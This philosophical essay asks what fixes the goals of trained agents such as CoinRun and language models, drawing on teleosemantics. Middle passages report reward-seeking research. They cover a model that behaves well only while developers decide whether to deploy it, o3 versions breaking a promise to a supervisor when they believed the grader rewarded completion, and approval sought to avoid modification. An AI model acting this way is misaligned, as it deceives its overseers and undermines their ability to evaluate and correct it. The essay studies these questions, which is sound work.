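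Butlin uses the same contrast to distinguish functions from goals. A feature of a network, such as a combination of weights, has the function of producing whatever effect led training to preserve it. AlexNet has many such features. A goal belongs to a whole system, because the whole system produces a sequence of outputs and encounters their consequences. A system has a goal when we can explain some of its outputs by their tendency to increase reward over an episode, and we can do so only if its training was sensitive to instrumental value.

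Whether a system has goals depends on its past, so an agent keeps its goals when its designers freeze its weights. Butlin prefers to define agents by their actions, which he understands as outputs with the right kind of cause. On his view, a network gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one in deployment. An alternative is to define agents as systems able to learn in the right way. On that definition, an untrained network that moved at random would already be an agent, and a frozen network would no longer be one.

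Butlin's verdict on language models depends on how they were trained. A base model has learned only to predict the next word of existing texts. When people use it to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so choosing words with later ones in mind would be useful. But its outputs never affected its inputs in training, where the next input came from the existing text whatever the model predicted. Butlin concludes that base models are not agents. Reinforcement learning can supply what they lack if a model's outputs affect its later inputs and the training evaluates whole sequences of outputs. According to Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on his later work, Butlin has since accepted that chatbots trained in this way are agents. He now treats base models as a borderline case, because they may be able to learn systematically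 from the text they are given.

### The imitator and Swampman

Suppose engineers record the moves that a fully trained DQN makes on millions of screens. They then train a second network by supervised learning, as AlexNet was trained, with the screens as inputs and DQN's moves as the correct labels. Suppose this works perfectly, so that the two networks would respond identically to every possible screen. On Butlin's view, only DQN has a goal.

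He accepts that, in a sense, the imitator also moves as it does because of the results, since the results explain why DQN moves that way. But the imitator's training was not sensitive to the results, and would have gone exactly the same way if the labels had come from an agent that was trying to lose. Instrumental value guided DQN's learning, but it explains the imitator's moves only because the imitator's training data came from DQN.

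Millikan's theory may assign functions more widely than this. She accepts that customs such as the handshake have functions, and most people learn to shake hands by copying others, without discovering for themselves what the gesture achieves. The imitator's moves are copies of DQN's, and the engineers presumably copied them because they scored well. Each move could therefore inherit the function of helping to score, even if the imitator as a whole had no goal in Butlin's sense.

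The imitator resembles Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules there form an exact duplicate of a living person. Swampman talks as the person would and goes home to the person's family. He has no history of selection or learning, so according to teleosemantic theories none of his states has a function, and he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this incredible, because Swampman certainly seems to want a drink if he reaches for a glass of water.

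Teleosemanticists usually accept the conclusion but deny that it counts against them, because they do not claim to be analysing what people ordinarily mean by "function" or "desire". Garson understands the selected-effects theory as a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H2O. Such a definition identifies what something is in nature, so our intuitions about an imaginary case do not refute it. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water. Garson also compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which likewise depends on the past. An accidental duplicate of someone's sister would not be a sister. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent immediately, but on this view he could become one as he learns.

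This reply is reasonable for Swampman, but the imitator is harder to dismiss because engineers often train networks to imitate other agents, and nobody will ever meet Swampman. The imitator does have a history, and its features have functions, so denying that it has goals is less drastic than denying that Swampman has a mind. But the denial seems to have no practical consequences. If the game changed while both networks could still learn in their original ways, DQN would adapt to recover its score, while the imitator would need a new set of labels. Once their weights are frozen, however, nothing they do will distinguish them, so if DQN is dangerous because of what it pursues, the imitator is equally dangerous.

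One could therefore base an account of goals on what happens inside a system when it acts and ignore how the system came to be that way. Butlin objects that such an account has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. His own view gives a principled reason for treating them differently and explains why DQN makes its moves. It is less suited to predicting what a system will do, and the fact that a network has no goals in Butlin's sense should not reassure an engineer.

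Even when a system has a goal, Butlin does not give a full theory of which goal it is. He explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward, but reward may be only what training used to choose among actions, and the agent's goal may be something in the game. Butlin's two conditions do not determine whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the right-hand end of the level, the coin or the reward.

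## Which of an action's effects is its goal?

When the CoinRun agent did well in training, its moves made the character run right and touch the coin. The game program then issued a reward, the training algorithm updated the weights, and the designers kept the resulting model, which they could use. All these effects help explain why agents like this one exist and behave as they do, so a theory that identifies goals with selected effects seems to give the agent too many goals. Philosophers met the same problem in biology.

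### Neander's antelope

Karen Neander gives the example of a species of mountain antelope with a trait that alters the structure of its haemoglobin. The altered haemoglobin increases the antelope's uptake of oxygen, which lets it live on higher ground, where it finds more food and so leaves more offspring. Papineau discusses the example in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación* (1998), the Spanish translation of one of his articles, and calls such a series a "concertina" of effects. Natural selection favoured the trait when it had all five effects, so its history does not seem to determine which one is its function.

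Neander accepts that all five effects are functions, but she asks which effect's absence would show that the trait itself, rather than some other part, had malfunctioned. If an antelope takes up no more oxygen than its ancestors did, the trait may have failed, or the antelope may have bad lungs. But if its haemoglobin has the old structure, the trait must be at fault. Altering the haemoglobin is therefore the function specific to the trait.

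One objection is that we can nearly always find an earlier effect. Lungs oxygenate the blood by creating pressure differences in tiny air sacs, so perhaps creating these differences is their specific function. Neander answers with a method from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who explains how an organism works by dividing it into systems, the systems into parts, and so on. A part's specific function is its most immediate effect at the lowest level where it is still undivided. At that level lungs oxygenate the blood, and the pressure differences appear only when we divide the lungs. This works as long as there is a right way to divide the organism.

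### From lungs to desires

Papineau proposes that a desire's satisfaction condition is its specific function in Neander's sense. Suppose a hungry person eats a spoonful of food. If all goes well, the arm moves, the spoon enters the mouth, food reaches the stomach, and the person digests it, stays healthy, survives and reproduces. Papineau wants to show that the desire is for food in the stomach, so he has to exclude the earlier and later effects.

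The earlier effects depend on what the person believes. Someone who thought the food was in a cupboard across the room would walk there instead of lifting the spoon. The desire is supposed to lead to food whatever the person believes, but to an arm movement only when the person has certain beliefs. Neander's test excludes the later effects. If food reaches the stomach and the person fails to digest it, the fault lies in the digestive system.

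The test can also identify a remote effect as the goal. Papineau imagines "super-brains", which have beliefs as we do but choose every action by working out what will maximize their reproductive success. A super-brain might want ice cream as a means to reproductive success, but it would lose interest if it learned that ice cream reduced its chances. Papineau says that he, by contrast, keeps drinking beer despite such information. If a super-brain fails to reproduce, its psychology has failed to perform its function. Even when bad digestion contributes to the failure, the super-brain has also made a mistake by planning as if its digestion worked.

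The test is harder to apply to desires than to lungs. A person who wants food and gets none need not have a defective desire. The cupboard may be empty, the person may have a false belief about it, or their arm may be broken. Papineau partly deals with this by giving the job of getting food to the whole psychological system that the desire activates, which should succeed if the person's beliefs are true. But neither a broken arm nor a bad stomach is a psychological fault. He also draws the boundary in different places. In a later paper, *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau says that a frog's prey-catching system has done its job once the frog catches a fly, because swallowing is the job of another mechanism. By that reasoning, hunger would be a desire for food in the mouth. The test is good at excluding distant effects such as reproduction, but not at choosing between neighbouring ones.

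### Why Papineau asks for beliefs and desires

Papineau contrasts people with "simpletons", creatures in which each inner state has a fixed trigger and a fixed response. His example is the frog. A small dark moving object causes a state in the frog's brain that makes it shoot out its tongue, whatever else is going on in its mind. The tongue movement doesn't vary with the frog's beliefs, so we can't exclude it as we excluded the arm movement. In the 1998 article, Papineau concludes that there is no definite fact about what the frog's state represents, and that only creatures that act on beliefs and desires together have states with determinate contents.

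A few innate drives would meet this requirement if they combined with sensory states to produce behaviour. Consciousness and sentence-like thoughts are not needed. Frogs do not meet it because the information that guides their fly-catching is not available for anything else. Physiologists have found separate channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, and damage to the frog's visual system can remove one of these abilities without removing the others.

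In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau is no longer sure that a creature must have desires in order to have specific ends, because Neander's test applies directly to the frog's prey-catching system. But the state in the frog's brain also belongs to a larger system that gets flies into the stomach, and to a still larger one that digests them. The state represents a fly relative to the prey-catching system, something that fills the stomach relative to the second system, and a source of nutrients relative to the largest. Papineau is willing to accept such relative contents as long as we always specify the system.

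One could say the same about people, whose hunger also belongs to a larger system that includes digestion. Papineau replies that if we want determinate contents, we have to insist that only the belief-desire system counts. This sounds more like a decision than a discovery, but it has some justification. A hungry person's beliefs guide each step towards eating, so different beliefs would produce different steps, but they don't guide the digestion that follows. The point at which beliefs stop guiding what happens is a real feature of the creature and a reasonable place to locate its goal.

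### The test applied to CoinRun

Neither of these papers discusses reinforcement learning, but we can apply Neander's test to the CoinRun agent by treating its network as one part of a larger system that also includes the game, the program that issues rewards, the training algorithm and the designers.

- **The designers keep and deploy the model.** They may abandon an excellent agent because they run out of money, which would not show that anything was wrong with the network.
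- **The algorithm updates the weights.** A bug in the algorithm could prevent this after a perfect run. Updates are also an unlikely goal for another reason. When the reward is just what the critic expected, the algorithm has little to correct, so an agent that always succeeded would bring about hardly any updates.
- **The program issues the reward.** If the character touches the coin and the program fails to add 10 points, the fault is in the program.
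- **The character touches the coin.** If the character falls into a pit on the way to the coin, the network is at fault. The game also has to supply a coin, but we can treat this as a Normal condition, like the presence of food for a hungry animal.
- **The character moves right.** If the way is clear and the network does not choose to go right, the network is again at fault.

The test therefore excludes the reward and everything that follows it, but not moving right. Moving right is a more immediate effect than reaching the coin, and choosing the move is more immediate still. In a creature with beliefs, we could exclude moving right because the character would have gone elsewhere if the creature had believed something different about the coin. But in CoinRun the coin was always on the right, and the agent may have had no belief about it that could vary.

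It is natural to count the network as the agent and leave out the reward program, because training changed only the network's weights and preserved them for their effects, whereas the designers wrote the reward rule in advance. Someone might object that an animal's reward machinery is inside its brain, so the reward program should count as part of the agent. The agent's specific function would then include producing reward.

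### Do trained agents want reward?

Many researchers describe trained agents as pursuing reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, as saying that an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". The paper also discusses the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals as maximizing a reward signal. That hypothesis is about how designers can express a goal, so it could be true even if no trained agent wanted reward.

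In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the textbook's description. His argument covers agents trained by model-free policy-gradient methods, such as the CoinRun agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He does not generally expect training to produce such agents.

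Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a can. This strengthens the computations for recognizing trash and picking it up. If the AI later discovers that the button produces reward, it has no obvious motive to press the button, because the earlier rewards did not strengthen any computation aimed at reward. Turner allows that thoughts about reward could also lead to reward, in which case training would strengthen them too, but he doubts that they would become the agent's main motive.

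One might object that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain state, selection for reward is equally selection for reaching that state. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it above all else. His answer is another form of Neander's problem, and it shows only that selection by itself does not favour reward over the coin as the agent's goal. Neander's test gives a reason to favour the coin.

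In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued that selection often does favour pursuing reward. Once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. He thought the two policies would do equally well only if reward matched task completion perfectly. Steve Byrnes replied that if reward and task completion matched in an agent's first experiences, the agent could come to want either or both, and that no realistic agent goes on to explore every situation in which they differ. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the two differed only when an AI seized control of its reward, but less plausible if small differences kept appearing. This happens when people rate a model's answers and the model can nearly always score a little higher by predicting their ratings.

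Wanting reward would not have helped the CoinRun agent earn more of it, since the coin was the only source. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins. They then train on many kinds of task that may have little in common except that the results are graded. Turner acknowledged that a broad range of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, and that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

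Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that it is natural for a model to learn a single goal that applies in every training task, and that reward is only one such goal. A model might want high reward over the whole episode, or a high return on its current action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. It might also want to influence what the deployed AI does, and give up reward when doing so helped. The first two goals lead to the same behaviour if reward comes only at the end of the episode and is not discounted. A model that wanted influence could be much harder to detect, because it would have a reason to behave well while its developers were deciding whether to deploy it.

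### Evidence from language models

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a language model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's implied the reverse.

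The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. In tests of coding style, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

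These results are hard to explain if the late version simply wanted to finish the task or to be honest, because it would then have behaved much the same in both copies. It behaved more like one of Papineau's super-brains, which give up an intermediate aim when they learn that it doesn't serve their ultimate end. The super-brains also show why, for some agents, we can't use Neander's test to rule out reward as the goal. If training built a network that works out what the grader will reward, a failure to get reward can be the network's own mistake. Getting reward, or at least the grader's approval, could then be its specific function.

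The experiment does not show that approval was the model's ultimate end. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and their measure does not distinguish the two. One possible test is to offer a model reward when it would serve no further purpose. But *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that one such model responded to nearly any question involving reward by speculating at length about what its testers wanted it to think, so its responses were compatible with almost any interpretation.

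### Agents without separate beliefs and desires

If pushmi-pullyu states control the CoinRun agent, it is a simpleton in Papineau's sense. His 1998 view implies there is no fact about whether its goal was to move right, to touch the coin or to get reward. On his later view, each answer can be correct relative to a different system. We might say the goal was to move right if we consider only the part of the network that steers, to touch the coin if we consider the network as a player of the training game, and to get reward if we include the reward program. Papineau thinks such answers can still be useful, because we attribute contents to keep track of when behaviour will have certain effects, and we may be interested in more than one effect. But it would be pointless to argue about which of the three the agent really wanted.

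An agent need not be very sophisticated to meet Papineau's requirement. For example, an agent that had to fetch either a coin or a key might use the same information about a level's layout for both purposes. A drive that only switched a fixed response on and off would not be enough. Papineau once suggested that a frog's state would have a determinate content if the frog stopped snapping when it was full, but he later withdrew the suggestion because the content of the drive would itself be relative to a system.

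The experiment on o3 also bears on this requirement. If the late version had one aim throughout, and changing its beliefs was enough to reverse its behavior, then its beliefs and desires were separable and there is a fact about what it wanted. But training on documents changes a network's weights, so it could have changed the model's aims as well as its beliefs. The researchers checked their method on three copies of another model, having trained one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the work, reports that on short programming tasks each copy consistently sided with the party it was trained to please. For those models, at least, the documents seem to have changed beliefs while leaving the main aim in place.

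## What was the goal if two outcomes always coincided in training?

In CoinRun's training levels, the character touched the coin exactly when it reached the right-hand end. We could not tell which of these outcomes was the network's goal by asking which failures would be its own fault. If some other fact determines the goal, it must be a fact about either the trained network or the history that produced it.

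### Two rewards, one network

Suppose a second team trains an agent on the same levels with a different reward program. The original program, R, gives a reward of 10 when the character touches the coin. The new one, R′, gives the same reward when the character reaches the spot just in front of the right-hand wall, whether or not a coin is there. Both programs end the episode when they give the reward. Since the coin is at that spot in every training level, the two programs always give the reward at the same moment.

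A simple policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's weights θ after each episode by

Δθ = α Σ A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t), summed over the steps t of the episode

Here s_t is the picture on the screen, a_t is the move, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to that move. The gradient ∇_θ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the move more probable, and α sets the size of the step. A_t, the advantage, is the discounted reward that followed the move minus the critic's estimate V(s_t):

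A_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … − V(s_t)

Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm used for CoinRun, is more complicated, but there too the reward program affects the weights only through the rewards r_t.

Now train one agent with each program, starting from the same weights and using the same levels and the same random numbers. At first the two policies are identical, and so are the two critics. The agents therefore make the same moves and receive the same pictures, and by assumption the programs make the same payments. Every advantage is then the same, so the first update is the same for both policies and both critics. The same reasoning applies to the next update, and to every later one. If θ_k and θ′_k are the weights of the two policies after k updates, then

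θ_k = θ′_k ⇒ r_t = r′_t ⇒ A_t = A′_t ⇒ θ_{k+1} = θ′_{k+1}

The two agents finish training with exactly the same weights.

This requires the programs to agree at every step, because discounting makes the timing of a reward matter. But they only have to agree about the episodes that occurred in training. If the teams used different random numbers, their agents would end up with different weights. Even so, if the programs agreed on every episode that could have occurred, each possible set of weights would be just as probable with one program as with the other, so nobody could tell from the weights which program a team had used.

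Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Some differences between reward functions, such as a difference of scale, never affect which behaviour is best. Others affect it only in situations that the observer has not seen. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end differ in this second way, and the derivation shows that looking inside the agent would not help the observer, because the difference did not affect the agent's internals either.

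The definition of goal misgeneralization classifies the two agents differently. If the coin is moved, both run past it to the right-hand end. The first agent earns little by R and counts as having misgeneralized, while its twin earns full reward by R′ and counts as a success. The definition compares an agent's behaviour with the reward its designers used, so it can distinguish two physically identical agents, but this does not imply that their goals differ.

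The twins' goals may still differ. If the content of thoughts depends on history, a physical duplicate need not share the original's thoughts, as in the Swampman case. The twins have different histories because one program responded to a coin and the other to a location.

### The frog and the fly

The fly-catching frog presents a version of this problem. It cannot tell a fly from a pellet, but most small dark moving things were flies where frogs evolved. The state that triggers its tongue might mean that there is a fly, or only that there is a small dark moving thing. Millikan and Neander disagree about which it means, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example to argue that natural selection cannot favour either interpretation.

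Fodor points out in *Against Darwinism* that anyone who selects mechanisms that catch flies, in a place where flies are the only small dark things, also selects mechanisms that catch small dark things. Saying that evolution selected a mechanism *for* catching flies is supposed to distinguish between these two descriptions, as "believes" would. A person can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star, though they are the same planet. Fodor thinks this creates a dilemma. If natural selection is only selection, it cannot distinguish between descriptions that apply to the same things. If it is selection *for*, it can, but then it already has the feature of thought that teleosemantics set out to explain.

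He allows that some selectors can make the distinction. Suppose Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, and the ones with the most elaborate roots fetch the best prices. She is selecting for price, not roots, because price is what she has in mind. If zinnias with short roots sold better, she would keep those. Natural selection has no intentions, so we cannot use them to make the distinction.

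The designers of CoinRun were in Granny's position. They wanted an agent that got the coin, so that is what *they* were selecting for. But a theory of content can't rely on anyone's intentions, and one that relied on theirs would equate the learned goal with the intended one.

Papineau thinks Fodor has misdiagnosed the problem with the frog example. Biologists want to know why a trait was advantageous, not just when, so they consider only causally relevant descriptions. Otherwise, any feature present whenever the frog's state was advantageous would be a candidate for what the state represents. This reply rules out many descriptions, but it leaves both "fly" and "small dark thing", because both are causally relevant. The frog ate because the thing was a fly, and its tongue shot out because the thing was small, dark and moving.

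### Selection of and selection for

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated causal relevance with a child's toy. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes it as a cylinder with three levels, separated by two layers with holes that are larger in the upper layer than in the lower one. Small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls go in at the top. After some shaking, the red balls are at the bottom, the blue ones are in the middle and the yellow ones are still at the top.

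The balls that reached the bottom of the toy were both red and small, so in Sober's terms there was selection *of* both properties. But there was selection *for* smallness alone, because the balls reached the bottom by being small. A larger red ball would have stayed higher up, and a small ball of another colour would have fallen through. Like natural selection, the toy has no mind, so causal facts are sometimes enough to ground the distinction for which Fodor brings in Granny's intentions.

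Many defenders of teleosemantics have applied this idea to the frog. They argue that the frog's mechanism was selected for detecting flies, because it would not have evolved if the small dark things had been pellets, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism for detecting red triangles. One difficulty is that the same reasoning seems to apply to flies themselves. If flies had not improved the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. This suggests that the frog's state means "fitness-enhancing thing here", and that every other representation in nature means the same.

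Artiga argues that the frog argument misuses Sober's test. With the toy, we ask which properties the small balls needed to reach the bottom. Colour was not one of them, because we can change it and get the same result. With the frog, changing either property changes the result. Frogs with this mechanism would have starved if the small dark things had not been flies, or if the flies had not been small and dark. To get a different answer, defenders of the argument have to imagine a frog with a different detector. Sober's test separates causes from properties that merely accompanied them, but here both properties were causes.

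Artiga also doesn't think we should rely on the imaginary frog. He compares "fly" with "protein X", where X is whatever makes flies nutritious. If flies had lacked X, what frogs evolved to catch would have depended on whether other animals with X were poisonous, too fast or too big. Frogs might have found it easier to keep eating flies and adapt to other proteins. These facts about other prey hardly seem relevant to what actual frogs represent.

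### Coin, wall or running right

Training in CoinRun is more like the toy than the frog's evolution was, because we can read the rule that did the selecting. With the character's movements kept the same, the program would still have given the reward if we had removed the wall behind the coin, but not if we had removed the coin. The wall is like the red colour of the small balls. Training produced agents that reached a wall, but it rewarded them for touching a coin, which seems to favour the coin as the agent's goal.

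However, the rival goal need not involve the wall. Every time the character touched the coin and received the reward, the update also strengthened running right. Running right was how the character got to the coin, so it helped cause the reward, unlike the colour of the balls. If the character had stopped halfway, it would have received no reward. In these levels the reward depended on running right, reaching the right-hand end and touching the coin. Since all three were causes, Sober's test does not distinguish between them.

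Running right was rewarded only because it led to the coin, whereas touching the coin would have been rewarded however the character got there. Someone who favours the coin as the goal can cite this asymmetry, which shows that running right was a means to touching the coin. But touching the coin was itself a means to the reward, so the asymmetry puts the candidates in order but doesn't determine which one was the goal, just as in Neander's chains of effects.

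One could also argue that if the coins had been on the left, training would have produced an agent that ran left. Like the argument about red triangles, this compares our agent with a different one, and Artiga's complaint applies to it. Suppose that this kind of network could learn to go to a fixed place where the coins were, but could never learn to recognize a coin. Training it with scattered coins would then have produced an agent that found hardly any. It would be odd if our agent's goal depended on how well some other network would have learned.

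The two agents' training histories give them different sets of candidate goals, a difference that cannot be seen in their weights. Touching the coin is a candidate for the first agent but not for its twin, because the coin had no influence on the rewards that shaped the twin. Each set still contains more than one goal.

Once the weights are frozen, though, this difference is no more useful for predicting behaviour than the difference between DQN and its imitator. The twins make the same moves through the same activity in the same network.

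### When the outcomes sometimes separate

The two outcomes often do not coincide perfectly in training. Suppose each coin is worth 10 points and 20 of 1,000 training levels have the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end. A policy that always runs to the right-hand end misses those 20 coins and collects 9,800 points, while one that always finds the coin collects 10,000. The first policy scores 98 per cent of the maximum, so training favours the second by two percentage points.

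That small difference can be enough. Once a policy reliably gets the coin in the other 980 levels, the critic predicts that it will, so the advantages there are close to zero and most of the remaining pressure comes from the 20 levels where the policy fails. But the updates can strengthen going to a displaced coin only if the agent sometimes happens to do so. A coin-seeking policy may also be worse at other parts of the game. If looking for the coin made the character clumsier, so that it died in 30 of the 1,000 levels, this policy would score 97 per cent and the wall-seeking one would do better. Langosco and colleagues found that separating the outcomes in a small share of levels can greatly change how agents behave, but the size of the share alone is not enough to predict which policy training will produce.

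An example in Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* makes it doubtful that 20 exceptions settle what the training was selecting for, and therefore what the goal is. A creature called Democritus has a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and makes him eat it. Most orange round things near him are peaches, but some are not. Martínez calculates how much the mechanism contributes to fitness, first as a detector of peaches and then as a detector of orange round things. The two results are equal, because both calculations add up the same meals. An orange round thing that is not a peach counts as a false alarm in the first calculation and as a correct detection that does less good in the second.

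The same is true of the wall-seeking policy. If we describe it as trying to reach the right-hand end, it succeeded 1,000 times and earned an average of 9.8 points. If we describe it as trying to get the coin, it succeeded 980 times at 10 points each and failed 20 times. The total is 9,800 points either way. The 20 exceptions make the policy a worse way of earning reward, but we can't tell from them whether it failed to do what it was for.

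Exceptions can also affect content by changing what the network retains. R and R′ give different rewards in the 20 levels, so the derivation no longer holds and the two programs can produce different weights. Suppose that R produces a state that varies with the coin's position and steers the character towards it, and that training preserved this state because it led to coins in those levels. Reaching the right-hand end cannot explain why that state exists. If no such state developed, the network kept its habit of running right because of the other 980 levels, where the two outcomes always coincided. Rare exceptions therefore make the coin a more probable goal before we know how training went, but they help to settle the content only if they affected the agent.

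Even then, other candidates remain. If every coin was yellow, an agent that went to yellow things would have done equally well. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes a more extreme candidate: every success of the frog's mechanism so far is also a case of catching either an insect before some future time *t* or a pellet after it. Similarly, the goal "touch the coin until the weights are frozen, and run to the end after that" fits any training, however many levels separate the outcomes. Bergman thinks that teleosemantics can exclude such candidates by counting only natural resemblances between past and present cases. He admits that this leaves natural resemblance unexplained, but many other areas of philosophy need the notion too.

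Martínez thinks it is a mistake to choose between the ordinary candidates, and instead constructs a single content from all of them. Being orange, being round and being good to eat tend to occur together because of the processes that make peaches what they are, so Democritus's state represents the kind of thing in which they occur together. This seems less promising for CoinRun, where the coin and the right-hand end went together because somebody wrote the level generator that way. We could say that the agent's goal was the coin-at-the-end, but we still wouldn't know what would satisfy that goal once the coin had moved.

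### Accepting that there is no single answer

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a single content. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) defends what he calls indeterminacy realism, the view that some representations have indeterminate contents. If he is right, a theory that predicts indeterminate contents for those representations describes them correctly.

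He argues from the fact that philosophers can't even agree on which answer a good theory should give about the frog. Some think a mental state's content should make sense of the animal's behaviour, which favours "fly" or "food". Others think it should reflect what the animal can distinguish, which favours "small dark thing". Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimus to support the second group. A brain state drives kimus up a hill towards red sunsets, which keeps them away from their predators. Natural selection favours the state for that reason, but Pietroski finds it implausible that the state represents the absence of predators, because the colour red triggers it. Bergman sees no neutral way to decide which intuition should count for more, and suggests that each is about something real.

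Disagreement alone is weak evidence, since philosophers disagree about many questions that presumably have answers. Bergman makes a better point, that the choice between the theories matters little. The rival theories agree that the frog's state helped its ancestors survive because it correlated with small dark things, flies and food. They disagree only about which of these relations to call "the content". Bergman proposes calling them all contents, and his later paper names the full set the representation's "indeterminacy profile". Each content in the profile is a respect in which a present case can resemble past successes. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it is right that something small and dark is there but wrong that a fly is.

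Bergman's argument is about representations that describe the world, and he says he has not considered directive ones. If we extend it to the CoinRun agent, the agent's profile contains running right, reaching the right-hand end and touching the coin. An agent that runs past a displaced coin to the end then satisfies two of these goals and fails the third. This fairly describes what happened, and it explains why one observer sees a failure and another sees an agent getting what it wanted.

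Extending the account to goals raises a problem that the frog case does not. Bergman stresses that the frog's contents complement each other, and one state can correspond to both flies and small dark things. But goals can compete. If the coin is behind the character, touching it requires running left. A profile that includes both touching the coin and running right does not tell us which goal the agent will pursue, although the weights determine that it will keep running right. A list of goals is therefore a poor substitute for studying the network.

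An older proposal by Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths also accepts several contents, but makes the right one depend on what we want to explain. A population geneticist might say that the frog detects things that enhance its fitness, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a neuroanatomist that it detects moving black dots. Artiga objects that if the content depends on the observer's interests, the theory no longer explains representation in natural terms. Bergman's version avoids this objection because the frog's state has all its contents whoever is studying it, and our interests influence only which one we mention.

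Other objections are harder to answer. People usually think of truth as all-or-nothing, but on Bergman's view a representation can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. He replies that correctness may not be the same as truth, and concedes that he would then have to explain how we can call representations true. His simplest version of teleosemantics also implies that the frog's state represents an image on the frog's own retina, which almost nobody believes. He leaves open whether to accept this or adopt a stricter theory.

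Bergman has also withdrawn one of his original arguments for his view about frogs. In 2021 he compared the frog's state to a vague word such as "tall", which is useful although no exact height makes a person tall. He now doubts that the two are alike, because the frog's state definitely meets the conditions for having several contents, whereas for any exact height it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition for having that height as its boundary.

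### Beliefs, desires and further learning

Artiga reports that Carolyn Price worries that if we accept indeterminate content in frogs, we will find it very hard to deny it in more complex creatures. This would be serious, because the belief that there is a fly in the room is surely not also a belief about small dark things. Bergman agrees that human beliefs have determinate contents, and thinks their role in inference explains why.

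Unlike the frog's state, a belief about a fly can arise from seeing it, hearing it or being told about it, and learning can add new sources. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark things after the pop of a pellet gun. If its state represented small dark things, the frog would now be missing what it was supposed to detect, even though it has become better at feeding itself. Bergman thinks it makes more sense to say the state represented flies, or edible things, all along. A belief also has no fixed effect, so its content can't be defined as the conditions under which one particular action succeeds. As with Millikan's umbrella in the closet, the common factor in all the successful uses is that there really is a fly.

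Bergman calls this argument somewhat impressionistic and mentions two difficulties. Peter Schulte suggested to him that the content of the learning frog's state might have changed as its triggers changed. Martínez has raised the case of beliefs that nobody could successfully act on, such as the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano when it erupted. Past successes may not determine what such a belief means. Bergman is optimistic that they do, but leaves the defence for another occasion.

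A similar argument could apply to goals. Suppose that in training the coin was sometimes on the left, sometimes overhead and sometimes behind a locked door. No single direction would always have led to reward, and the successful episodes would have had little in common except the coin. There would then be far fewer candidates for the agent's goal than if it had only ever had to run right. The agent would need varied means to the same outcome for this, but not human-like beliefs.

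The learning frog also suggests a way to tell the twins apart. Suppose both teams resume training with the coins now scattered. The first agent would probably learn to go to the coins, while its twin would keep running to the right-hand end. Bergman's reasoning implies that the first agent had the coin as its goal all along and has now become better at getting it, whereas Schulte's implies that its goal has changed. Schulte's description seems at least as good here, because the twins were the same network until training resumed and diverged only because their reward programs began to reward different behavior.

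## Do consumer-based and informational theories name different goals?

Bergman lets the frog's state have several contents at once. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each think it has only one. Millikan says the state represents food, and Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving. If the same disagreement arose over trained agents, two people who knew everything about an agent's network and training could still disagree about what its goal was.

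### Food, or something small and dark

The consumer of the frog's state is its prey-catching system, whose job is to feed the frog. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Millikan's reasoning, this system did its job only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the state represents food. This content explains why frogs succeeded when they did. It also seems to rule out that the state represents anything between the fly and the brain, such as the light that reaches the eye, since light doesn't feed frogs. The state need not be reliable, because frogs could snap at many dust specks and still catch enough food.

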